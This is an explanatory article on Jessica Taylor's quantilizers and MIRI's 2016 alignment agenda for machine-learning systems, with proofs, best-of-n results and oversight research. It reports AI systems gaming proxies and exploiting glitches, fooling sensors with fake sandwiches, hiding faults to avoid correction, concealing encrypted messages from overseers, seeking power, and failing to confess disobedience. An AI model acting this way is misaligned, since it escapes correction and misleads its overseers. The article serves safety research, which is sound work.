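# Jessica Taylor's quantilizers and MIRI's 2016 machine-learning agenda

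## Why MIRI began a second line of research in 2016

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that picks at random among its better options instead of taking the single best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep smarter-than-human AI safe. In 2016 Taylor and three colleagues set out a wider program of eight research problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems act as their operators intend. They assumed that engineers would build advanced AI with methods like those of current machine learning. Both the quantilizer and the program came from the worry that an AI system will pursue the goal its designers wrote down, and that this goal will be somewhat wrong.

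### MIRI in 2015, and Taylor's arrival

MIRI was a small organisation. It told donors in 2016 that its budget had been $950,000 in 2014 and $1.65 million in 2015. In an overview from the period, MIRI listed three research objectives: agents that reliably pursue the goals their designers give them, systems that learn human values, and systems that keep cooperating with their operators even when their programmers have made mistakes. Most of the work went into the first objective.

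MIRI's research team grew in the summer of 2015. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, had just become executive director, and MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported its largest fundraiser so far, $629,123 from 258 donors. According to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015), the core research team had three members when the fundraiser began: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder; Benya Fallenstein; and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who had done applied machine learning in industry. Taylor joined on 1 August, and Andrew Critch, whose mathematics doctorate dealt with machine-learning models, followed a month later. LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch, all hired within half a year, had some background in machine learning and would staff the new program.

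Taylor had recently finished a master's degree in computer science at Stanford and had an offer from Google to do machine-learning research. She recalled years later, in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, that she took a pay cut to join MIRI because alignment seemed more important than whatever she would have worked on at Google, and because she liked the people at MIRI and their conversations.

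She also worked extensively on MIRI's older, more mathematical program. In 2015 MIRI announced a paper she wrote with Fallenstein and Soares on reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about what a program will do, even when that program consults the same oracle. She also co-wrote "Logical Induction" (2016), which describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Taylor counts both papers among her best research, so the second program should not be read as a rejection of the first.

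### What goes wrong with a written-down goal

A *utility function* assigns every outcome a number that represents how good it is. An *expected utility maximizer* is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximizes the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*. AI researchers commonly model an ideal agent this way.

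The model is harmless as long as U covers everything the operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the notice that introduced the quantilizer, gives an example in which U does not. A maximizer has the task of making money on the stock market, and its utility function does not account for market crashes. If the most profitable strategy would cause a crash, the agent will follow it anyway, because the crash has no effect on its score.

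*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, quotes a more general description of the mechanism by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. When a system optimizes over many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't lower its score and may raise it slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, the "optimal" solution can be very bad.

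A *proxy* is a written-down goal that only approximates what the designers want. MIRI argued that advanced systems would have to pursue proxies, because teaching a machine every detail of human values would take an enormous effort over generations. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure which tracks a goal in ordinary cases tends to stop tracking it when someone pushes it to extremes. Taylor gives the example of a paperclip factory. Among ordinary factories, the number of paperclips produced is a fair guide to a factory's usefulness to its owner. But a factory that makes an extremely high number of paperclips is probably terrible for the owner, because the owner also wanted the steel, the electricity and the surrounding town for other purposes.

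Designers may not be able to ensure that the proxy is accurate by testing it, because tests on ordinary behaviour can miss large errors on rare actions. Suppose the proxy is off by only one point on average over the range of things people ordinarily do, and that people would take one bizarre action once in a million times. The proxy could overrate that action by a million points and add only one point to the average error. Such tests would hardly ever turn up the action, but a maximizer would find it because it searches all the actions for the highest score.

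More capable systems make this worse. Taylor and colleagues consider a program that learns to play a video game and is rewarded according to its score. A weak learner has to play the game more or less as the designers meant. A stronger one may discover glitches that yield huge scores, and then it will exploit them and ignore the game. A system that can model its programmers also has an incentive to hide a fault in its objective, because programmers who notice the fault will want to repair it, and the repair would interfere with what the system is currently pursuing.

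Taylor and colleagues describe two broad approaches, whose names they take from MIRI's earlier work. *Value specification* is research on stating the intended goal correctly, and *error tolerance* is research on keeping a system safe even when its stated goal is somewhat wrong. They concede that the distinction is sometimes unclear. The quantilizer is a clear example of error tolerance, since it is designed to limit the damage from a faulty utility function.

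### Why settling for "good enough" fails

Taylor and colleagues point out that giving a maximizer a smaller goal, which is one way to ask less of it, does not stop it from maximizing. If its goal is to make 1,000 paperclips and no more, it can still maximize the probability that it has made 1,000. It can use every available resource to recount them and make sure its sensors are working.

A better version changes the agent to a *satisficer*, which accepts any action whose expected result passes a set threshold. The economist Herbert Simon described the idea in 1956, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). Once a satisficer finds an action that passes the threshold, it has no reason to keep looking for a better one, so the pressure toward extreme plans seems to disappear.

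Satisficing does not entirely remove the danger of extreme plans. Taylor and colleagues imagine telling a clever system to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips, with a 99.9% probability of success as the threshold. The system considers strategies one by one and stops at the first that passes. That might be "make as many paperclips as is physically possible", which is very unlikely to fall short of the target. The system then carries out the plan that the threshold was supposed to prevent. The threshold sets a minimum score for a plan but does not limit how extreme the plan may be. Satisficing is safe if the search reaches the easy strategies first, but the definition of a satisficer does not guarantee this. Bostrom himself acknowledged the flaw.

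MIRI also objected in the 2015 notice that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do the work. This is acceptable by the satisficer's standard, because maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold.

Both objections rest on the fact that the satisficer's rule does not distinguish between a normal plan and a strange one if both meet its threshold. Taylor's quantilizer adds a probability distribution in which normal actions are more likely, and draws at random from the best-scoring part of it.

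### The program MIRI already had

MIRI's older program, *agent foundations*, began with much more basic questions about safety. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that extensive testing and an intuition that a system will keep working are not enough to justify trusting something more intelligent than its makers. One also needs to understand exactly what problem the system is solving. They use chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe reasoned that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution using trees of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but without that concept it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program.

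Soares and Fallenstein wanted concepts of that kind for reasoning in general. They asked how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, and what makes one decision procedure better than another. They also asked how a reasoner should treat mathematical claims it has not had time to prove, and on what grounds it can trust a reasoner more intelligent than itself. These questions arise whatever techniques engineers end up using, and the program deliberately took no position on which techniques would produce advanced AI or when it would arrive.

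### The launch in May 2016

On 4 May 2016 MIRI published Taylor's announcement of a program that assumed, at least for the sake of argument, that techniques similar to the machine learning in use at the time would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in general reasoning. Russell had asked AI researchers what happens if they succeed, and Taylor narrowed the question to what happens if they succeed in this way. Recent progress in deep learning had suggested that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be both powerful and general. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, half of MIRI's research team, would spend most of their time on the question for at least a year and the rest on the older agenda. The announcement listed eight initial technical problems.

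The program's target was "task AI", a system that carries out instructed tasks of limited scope. Taylor contrasted it with what Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that tries to optimize the world over the long term. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a 2016 talk, Taylor gives "build a million houses" and "cure cancer" as examples of tasks, and excludes "learn human values and do what humans would approve of on reflection" as too abstract. Humans would help a task AI by clarifying the goal and checking its plans, while the system did most of the intellectual work, ideally without needing much more computing power than an unsafe competitor. Taylor hoped that such systems would be enough to prevent global catastrophes, so that people could take their time over anything more ambitious.

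The talk also lists the program's assumptions: that future AI would look like a stronger version of current machine learning, that AGI would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that building task AI was a good idea that researchers could already usefully study. Taylor was not confident that all of these were true, but she thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. When MIRI took questions from the public in October 2016, she gave more detail about the thought experiment behind the agenda, which the paper leaves out. The team had asked what research it would do if it knew that technology qualitatively like deep learning would be enough for AGI in about 20 years.

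This was an odd bet for MIRI, which was by its own account rather pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless the field developed techniques more principled than machine learning. But this pessimism was also a reason for the program. If less principled techniques produced advanced AI first, and soon, somebody would have to make it safe anyway. In a discussion of the 2016 fundraiser, a MIRI researcher described the agenda as work for a scenario with little time left and no great improvement on deep learning to rely on.

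One of the October questioners asked why MIRI, which prided itself on neglected research, was moving into such a busy field. Taylor answered that the specific problems on the list were still neglected. She also argued that if AGI came soon, less safety research would have been done beforehand, so work aimed at that case was more valuable. She added that machine-learning systems are concrete, so they are easier to think about, and that good early papers could give others something to build on. Soares denied that MIRI had changed strategy. He said the second agenda was the natural result of hiring people with their own views of the problem.

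In August 2016, MIRI published Soares's review of its progress. By then, Taylor was leading a program that took up about half of the research effort. Soares wrote that work on error tolerance in 2015 had fallen short of his expectations and that value specification had been a low priority. The machine-learning agenda concentrated on those two areas, which suggests that there was also a gap in MIRI's research to fill. He predicted modest progress on both for 2016 and said it was too early to tell whether any breakthrough would come.

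### Between two other agendas

By then there was a third research agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), whose lead authors were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain and whose co-authors included Paul Christiano of OpenAI. *New paper*, the MIRI post that presented the finished machine-learning agenda, compares how the three agendas' authors chose problems to work on. Agent foundations starts from the long-term problems that researchers understand least, on the theory that these will need the most work and are most likely to change researchers' overall understanding. "Concrete Problems" starts from the long-term problems that apply most directly to existing systems, because AI researchers can connect them to their current work.

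Taylor's agenda falls between agent foundations and "Concrete Problems." Like "Concrete Problems," it is based on machine learning, but it deals with how systems far more capable than any that existed in 2016 might fail. Taylor and colleagues say that they spent less space on extending existing research and more on surveying new directions. Their eight topics don't include safe exploration, a "Concrete Problems" topic about how a learning system can try things out without doing harm, which engineers could study on the systems they had. Nor do they include decision theory, a part of agent foundations that isn't tied to any particular system. Where the three agendas overlap, they address the same difficulty at different levels of abstraction. Agent foundations covers how an agent can represent the real world at all, Taylor's agenda covers how to give a learning system goals about the world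 instead of about its sensor readings, and "Concrete Problems" covers how to stop a system from tampering with its reward.

Christiano is a personal link between the two 2016 agendas. In her announcement, Taylor thanked Yudkowsky and Christiano for seeding many of the initial ideas, and according to the agenda paper, conversations with Christiano inspired some of its topics. But he did not share MIRI's general outlook. In the October session, Soares said that he and Christiano had an important disagreement about how hard alignment would be without a principled theory of how a system reasons. He thought this was one of the main reasons they prioritized different projects.

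Taylor and colleagues also require alignment techniques to keep working as systems become more intelligent, a demanding standard they credit to Christiano. Otherwise, what people can do safely with AI will fall behind what they can do efficiently, and anyone in a hurry will be tempted to give up safety. They therefore rule out as a long-term solution any method that works only because the system has not yet discovered some fact or thought of some strategy.

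## How a quantilizer chooses, what it guarantees and where it fails

Like a maximizer, a quantilizer has a utility function U that scores its actions. It also has a *base distribution* p, which gives each action a probability and which the designers believe to be fairly safe. They might base p on what people do in the same situation. The designers then pick a number q, greater than 0 and at most 1, and the agent chooses in three steps:

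1. It ranks all actions by expected utility.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top, adding up the actions' base probabilities, until the total reaches q.
3. It draws one action at random from this top part, keeping the relative odds that the actions had in p.

The third step divides each base probability by q. An action that people take 2% of the time gets a 20% chance if it falls in the top tenth. If the last action added would push the total probability past q, only the part that fits counts. Because q is a share of probability, not of the number of actions, a thousand variants of a strange plan take up very little of the top tenth if people would hardly ever carry out any of them.

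With q = 1 the agent imitates p. As q shrinks toward 0, it approaches a maximizer that can take only actions with nonzero probability under p. MIRI described a quantilizer built on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose each action *a* has a hidden cost c(*a*) that U leaves out. The cost function can be any non-negative function, and neither the agent nor its designers need to know it. A q-quantilizer's expected cost is then at most 1/q times the expected cost of drawing an action from p.

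The proof is short. Let Q(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*. This is p(*a*)/q in the top part, possibly less for the last action, and 0 below, so Q(*a*) ≤ p(*a*)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by c(*a*) preserves the inequality because c(*a*) is not negative. Adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(*a*) c(*a*) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(*a*) c(*a*).

The proxy overrates the one-in-a-million action from the earlier example by a million points. A maximizer chooses that action every time, while a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it at most once in 100,000 times and so loses at most ten points on average.

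Taylor also proved in 2015 that no other rule with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. Suppose a rule P keeps its expected cost within 1/q times the base's for every possible cost function. One such function is zero except at a single action *a*. For that function, the rule's expected cost divided by the base's is P(*a*)/p(*a*), so this ratio cannot exceed 1/q. The same reasoning applies to every action, so each has a cap of P(*a*) ≤ p(*a*)/q. To maximize expected utility under these caps, the rule should give the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

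### Choosing q

If the proxy overrates actions by k on average under p, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. A smaller q raises the proxy score but loosens this bound. Taylor showed in 2016 that if only a limit on the proxy's average error under p is known, the choice with the best worst case is a quantilizer for some q, or doing nothing if no quantilizer can guarantee a positive value.

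Suppose, for illustration, that the proxy scores under p are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that k is 0.005. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed true value is 1 − q/2 − k/q.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected loss, k/q | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
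| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5.00 | about −4 |

The guarantee is highest at q = √(2k), which is 0.1 here. At q = 0.01 it is no better than the guarantee for imitating p. But the proxy score rises throughout the table as q falls, so designers who watch only the proxy get no warning that the guarantee is getting worse. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in agent foundations, objects that it is unclear how anyone would estimate the error or pick an acceptable risk, and that lowering q seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. If k were really 0.05 in the example, a designer who chose q = 0.1 would have a guarantee of 0.45 instead of 0.90.

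### Repeated choices

Taylor pointed out that the bound weakens quickly when a quantilizer makes many separate choices. Suppose an agent twice names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that number as its score, with p uniform. If it quantilizes each round separately at q = 1/8, both numbers always lie between 0.875 and 1. Under p this happens only once in 64 times, so if a cost arises only when both numbers are that high, its expected value can be 64 times what it is under p. For ten separate rounds, the bound is over a billion. If the agent instead quantilizes the two numbers as one choice, it draws from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the bound stays at 8, but the average total falls from about 1.88 to 1.67.

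The bound stays at 1/q if the hidden costs of the rounds add up, but Taylor warned that this assumption can be dangerous. She imagined an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the result as a program. One sequence of trades could encode a hostile AI. Because p would make each of those trades half the time, someone who assumed additive costs would conclude that the sequence is at most twice as costly as ordinary trading. Quantilizing each trade separately would not produce this sequence, but the example shows that the assumption can lead someone to badly underestimate costs.

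The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy later extended quantilization to sequences of decisions. In her model, the world has finitely many states, each action leads to the next state with known probabilities, and each state carries an unknown penalty. Dividing how often the agent visits a state by how often a trusted reference policy would visit it gives a ratio for that state. Kosoy's agent maximizes its expected reward minus a constant times the largest of these ratios. The largest ratio takes the place of 1/q. She gave an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the problem grows. The method still assumes that penalties add up over time, and it only covers harms that depend on the states in the model. If a model of the stock trader leaves out the file on the other computer, the method does not protect against what the file contains.

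*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also applies quantilization to agents that learn over many steps, here from a reward signal that is sometimes wrong. The designer has to set the agent's threshold in advance, and the paper leaves open how the agent could adjust it as it learns.

### Hidden costs in ordinary behaviour

The guarantee is also weak if ordinary actions already do large hidden harm. Taylor's example is the butterfly effect. A trivial act may eventually turn out very well or very badly for the world, and a superintelligence might be able to predict which. When people act, the huge expected harms and benefits roughly cancel. A quantilizer limits how much more often the harmful acts occur, but it doesn't have to keep the beneficial ones, so it could cause up to 1/q times the usual harm without the benefits that used to offset it.

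Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this problem arises. He divides the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward, which they left out. He assumes that human demonstrations lose at most k in implicit reward on average. If the implicit reward has a maximum, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. Taylor's non-negative costs are the case where that maximum is zero. If the implicit reward has a minimum but no maximum, either maximizing or pure imitation gives a better guarantee. If it has neither, only exact imitation guarantees anything, because one enormously good action in the demonstrations may offset an enormously bad one, and any change in their probabilities can upset that balance.

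Carey's analysis also counts against a common alternative, an agent that picks the action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour. Such an agent puts all its probability on one action, and all the harm that the proxy misses may be concentrated in that action.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. Carey recorded 901 human attempts.
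- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. There were 3,835 human attempts.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a known trick for scoring without limit. The 380 human games came from a public dataset.

He trained neural networks to imitate only the best-scoring fraction q of the attempts, with q between 0.01 and 0.5. He compared them with networks that imitated all the attempts and with reinforcement-learning agents that maximized the proxy.

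In all three tasks, the maximizers exploited the proxy, getting high proxy scores but low true ones, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation, but quantilizers with a larger q did not. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee requires the implicit reward to have a maximum, which it had only in Pinball, so the guarantee did not cover the one clear improvement over imitation. Carey notes that the networks only approximate true quantilizers and learn from a limited sample of attempts, so their performance could fall short of the guarantee.

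### Where the base distribution comes from

Taylor's approach still needs a base distribution that is both safe and useful. Its expected cost must be low enough that designers can tolerate 1/q times as much, and it must include good solutions often enough for the top fraction to contain them. If people would come up with a useful plan once in a billion tries, a 0.01-quantilizer carries it out at most once in ten million. *Embedded Agency* compares the base distribution to a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Designers have to trust the heap as a whole, though not each apple, and it is unclear where they would get such a heap.

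A satisficer can build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI argued that a quantilizer can avoid this flaw as long as its base distribution p makes such delegation rare. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds another agent.

Randomness gives little protection without a suitable base distribution, as a result about power-seeking shows. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli argue that agents tend to seek power, meaning that they favour actions that keep more options open. In their Pac-Man example, the player can either die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. For every utility function that ranks death highest, swapping death's score with either fruit's produces another that ranks that fruit highest, so most utility functions favour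 staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency also holds for satisficers and for quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over the available outcomes. The proof does not cover a base distribution in which power-seeking is rare, which is the kind Taylor had in mind.

A 2021 Alignment Forum post argued that quantilizing is no better than limiting how much a system can output. An optimizer that can output only n bits chooses among about 2ⁿ strategies. According to the post, it scores about the same as a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ, give or take a fixed number of bits. The quantilizer does at least as well because the best n-bit strategy makes up roughly 1/2ⁿ of all strategies, so the quantilizer's top fraction is at least as good. The optimizer can roughly match the quantilizer because a random list of about 2ⁿ strategies probably contains one from that top fraction, and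 n bits are enough to specify its position. Since MIRI had already judged output limits unsatisfactory, the post concluded that quantilizers were a failure too.

The argument compares only scores on the stated goal, not hidden costs. It also assumes a base distribution that favours strategies with short descriptions. If p reflects human behaviour instead, an n-bit optimizer, unlike a quantilizer, may be certain to take an easily described action that people would almost never take.

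### Sampling from language models

Language models are a practical source for p, because they learn to imitate human text and engineers can easily sample from them. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers asking a model how a good person would carry out a task, sampling many answers and returning the best. The system is no more capable than a random good person if it takes only one sample. Taking more samples makes it more capable but also draws on rarer answers, one of which could come from the model playing a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant biologist. The method also requires a lot of computation, since finding a one-in-a-thousand answer takes about a thousand samples. Jermyn concluded that quantilizing adds little to the safety or usefulness of the underlying model.

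One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate anyone, not safer than the model they sample from. The commenter also thought an unsafe training distribution was a bigger problem than the trade-off between capability and safety.

Engineers already use a close relative of the quantilizer called *best-of-n sampling*. They draw n responses from a language model, score them with a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, and keep the one with the highest score. A response can be kept only if it is among the n draws, so its chance of being kept is at most n times its base probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact formula for best-of-n probabilities that implies the same cap. Best-of-n therefore has the quantilizer's guarantee with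 q = 1/n.

However, best-of-n has a lower average score than a quantilizer with the same cost bound. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n averages n/(n + 1). For n = 10 this is 0.909, against 0.95 for a 0.1-quantilizer, because about 35% of the time none of the ten draws is in the top tenth. Best-of-n needs 19 samples to reach 0.95, which raises its cost bound from 10 to 19. Drawing 1,000 responses and picking one at random from the best 100 comes close to a true 0.1-quantilizer, but it takes a hundred times as many samples as best-of-10.

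### What happens when n grows

Experiments with best-of-n show that selecting too strongly by a proxy can make outcomes worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) was an early study of this effect. It used a "gold" reward model to stand in for the true goal and found that the gold score rises at first, then falls as selection by the proxy gets stronger.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern with a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. On harder and more varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

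Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that under certain conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. This allows the true reward to keep rising, although they describe a rise and then a fall as inevitable. They propose stopping at the peak, and finding it requires some responses whose true quality is known.

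Whether the true value declines depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on selecting the top fraction by a proxy, as a quantilizer does. Selection keeps helping if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. If extreme errors are much more common, selecting harder eventually lowers the true value. The quantilizer's bound assumes the worst case, so it can be much too pessimistic about a proxy whose extreme errors are rare.

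Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the loss from best-of-n can grow with the square root of n. This is slower than the quantilizer's bound allows because they limit the average squared error, which counts rare large errors more heavily. They propose a method that ignores responses below a reward threshold and favours the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. The method also limits how much more likely any response can become. Its guarantee does not get worse as the number of samples grows, unlike that of best-of-n.

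Yu and colleagues, one of whom helped develop that method, consider it too conservative because it penalizes all unusual responses equally, a criticism that also applies to quantilizers. They instead train a second network on typical responses and lower a response's reward when this network predicts it poorly, a sign that the reward model may be unreliable for that response. With this correction, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On the harder tasks, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, so the correction only partly solved the problem when the tasks differed from those used to train the second network.

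Better reward models also make stronger selection safer. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fitted a formula that relates true performance to the strength of selection and the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments. In the quantilizer's terms, more data lowers k, so designers can more safely use a smaller q.

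### Cost and training

Quantilizers have remained mostly theoretical. LessWrong's entry on *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Google DeepMind considered limits on optimization in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and expected them to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict an agent's planning even when that planning is harmless.

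It is also unclear how to train a quantilizer directly, which would avoid the need to draw many samples. A commenter on Taylor's 2015 proof pointed out that ordinary training needs a measurable objective, whereas the guarantee has to hold for every possible hidden cost function. They suggested protecting only against cost functions that a second network could learn, and training the two networks together. In 2026 a reader of the research organisation Forethought's newsletter brought up quantilizers in response to a proposal for risk-averse AI. One of the proposal's authors called them "a cool idea" but said that how to train one was still an open problem.

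## The eight problems of the machine-learning agenda

For all eight problems, Taylor and colleagues adopted a standard they credited to Christiano, that a solution must keep working for far more capable systems and must not rely on those systems' ignorance. They had in mind guarantees such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", because they were considering systems that could cause a catastrophe with one mistake. Most uses of machine learning need only a low error rate. They also ruled out solutions that would work in theory but require too many resources in practice. Most of the methods they suggested are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still work on several of the problems, often under other names.

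### Keeping people involved

The first three problems concern systems that consult people, copy them or make their own work easier for people to check. *Inductive ambiguity identification* means getting a system to detect when its training examples don't settle how to treat a new case, and to ask someone. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with an old parable. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network has only learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A better classifier would detect that its training pictures included no Soviet tanks under clouds, and would ask someone about such pictures.

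"Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, a method from 2008, came closest to the guarantee they wanted. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs a symbol for "ambiguous", a person supplies the label, and the learner drops the hypotheses that no longer fit. Labeling a bright picture of an American tank, for instance, would show whether the user cares about the type of tank or about brightness. If there are 100 hypotheses and the labels contain no errors, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most 99 questions.

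In the talk MIRI published, Taylor described a version with uncertain labels as a game. Each example has a true answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a person would call a picture a cat. The learner loses at once if it gives an answer off by more than a small margin ε. It can instead pass and see one person's label. The learner can very probably win with a limited number of passes, but only if the set of hypotheses is simple, for example small and finite.

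The guarantee also requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. If none is, the surviving hypotheses may all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will not ask. Taylor thought this was the realistic case, because the world is too complicated for any hypothesis that fits inside the system. She was working on a weaker assumption, under which the system's prior Q over possible labellings *f* only has to contain a "grain of truth" about a better, unknown prior P:

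Q(*f*) ≥ P(*f*)/k for every *f*.

This resembles the quantilizer's cap on probabilities. No labelling can be more than k times as likely under P as the system estimates, so the expected cost of the system's mistakes is at most k times what it estimates. Early results were encouraging for some kinds of learning, but the work was unfinished.

Current language models still often fail to ask for clarification. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained agents learned to do so on new tasks where the user's contact was ambiguous. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as the penalty for wrong answers rose, models' decisions moved further from the best policy given their stated confidence.

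*Robust human imitation* replaces a written goal with an instruction to act as a trusted person would after thinking it over. It is difficult to find a score that always rises as the imitation gets better. Taylor and colleagues considered training a second network to tell the system's answers from a person's, and rewarding the system when that network fails. But if the second network can judge grammar but not content, the system learns only to write grammatical answers. They also doubted that imitation would work for hard tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

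Large language models have since shown that imitation can produce capable systems, but developers do not rely on imitation alone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they first train a model on internet data and then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as mathematics and coding. The second stage rewards results whether or not a person would have reached them the same way, so it weakens the safety argument for imitation.

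*Informed oversight* is the problem of training a system to act in ways that its overseer can accurately judge. An overseer can misjudge a system even when it is more intelligent than the system. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that is meant to write novels but can reword an existing one instead. A much cleverer reader may not notice, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. In a more extreme example, a system draws cats and hides an encrypted message in the least significant bits of the image. Those bits should be random anyway, so no overseer can distinguish the message from noise without the key.

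Taylor and her coauthors took up Christiano's suggestion to train the system to produce both an action and a report on that action. A system that writes stories, for example, would submit each story with a list of the works it borrowed from. It would be rewarded for an informative report even if the report lowered the story's score. They did not know what form the reports should take. A report designed to disclose plagiarism and hidden messages might omit another kind of misconduct that nobody had thought of.

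Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) cite the 2016 agenda among the work they build on in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research plan. They propose learning a reward function from people's feedback, then using the resulting agents to help people evaluate the next, more capable ones.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method much like the action and report. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalised for admitting that it cheated. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model disobeyed and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

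Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward, because a judge can readily check a specific admission. However, a report that nothing went wrong can be as hard to check as the answer itself. They also acknowledge that a model may answer its developers' questions honestly but leave out what they did not know to ask about, which was the problem with reports in 2016.

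The general problem of oversight remains unsolved. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), four oversight methods all succeeded less often in earlier tests as the overseen system grew stronger. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such methods in production.

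### Goals about the world

A reinforcement learner gets its reward through its sensors, so it can get the same reward by fooling them as by doing the task. The problem of *generalizable environmental goals* is how to give a system a goal about the world itself. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is there. A fake sandwich that looks and weighs the same as a real one gets the same reward, and nothing in the training data favours the real one. Better sensors are harder to fool, but a capable enough system may still fool them.

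They sketched another approach. Suppose the system has learned a model of the world in which each state S contains a great many variables. The designers put a real sandwich in the room while the system watches, and note which state G the model assigns to the situation. A function φ then reduces each state to a short list of features, and the utility function compares these with the features of G:

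U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖².

The highest score is 0, for a state whose features match exactly. The difficulty is choosing φ. In state A there is a real sandwich. In state B the system has put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button. The sensor readings are the same in both states, but they would differ later if the system moved the camera, because the new view would show that the picture is paper. If the designers choose features that predict future observations well, φ will probably distinguish A from B.

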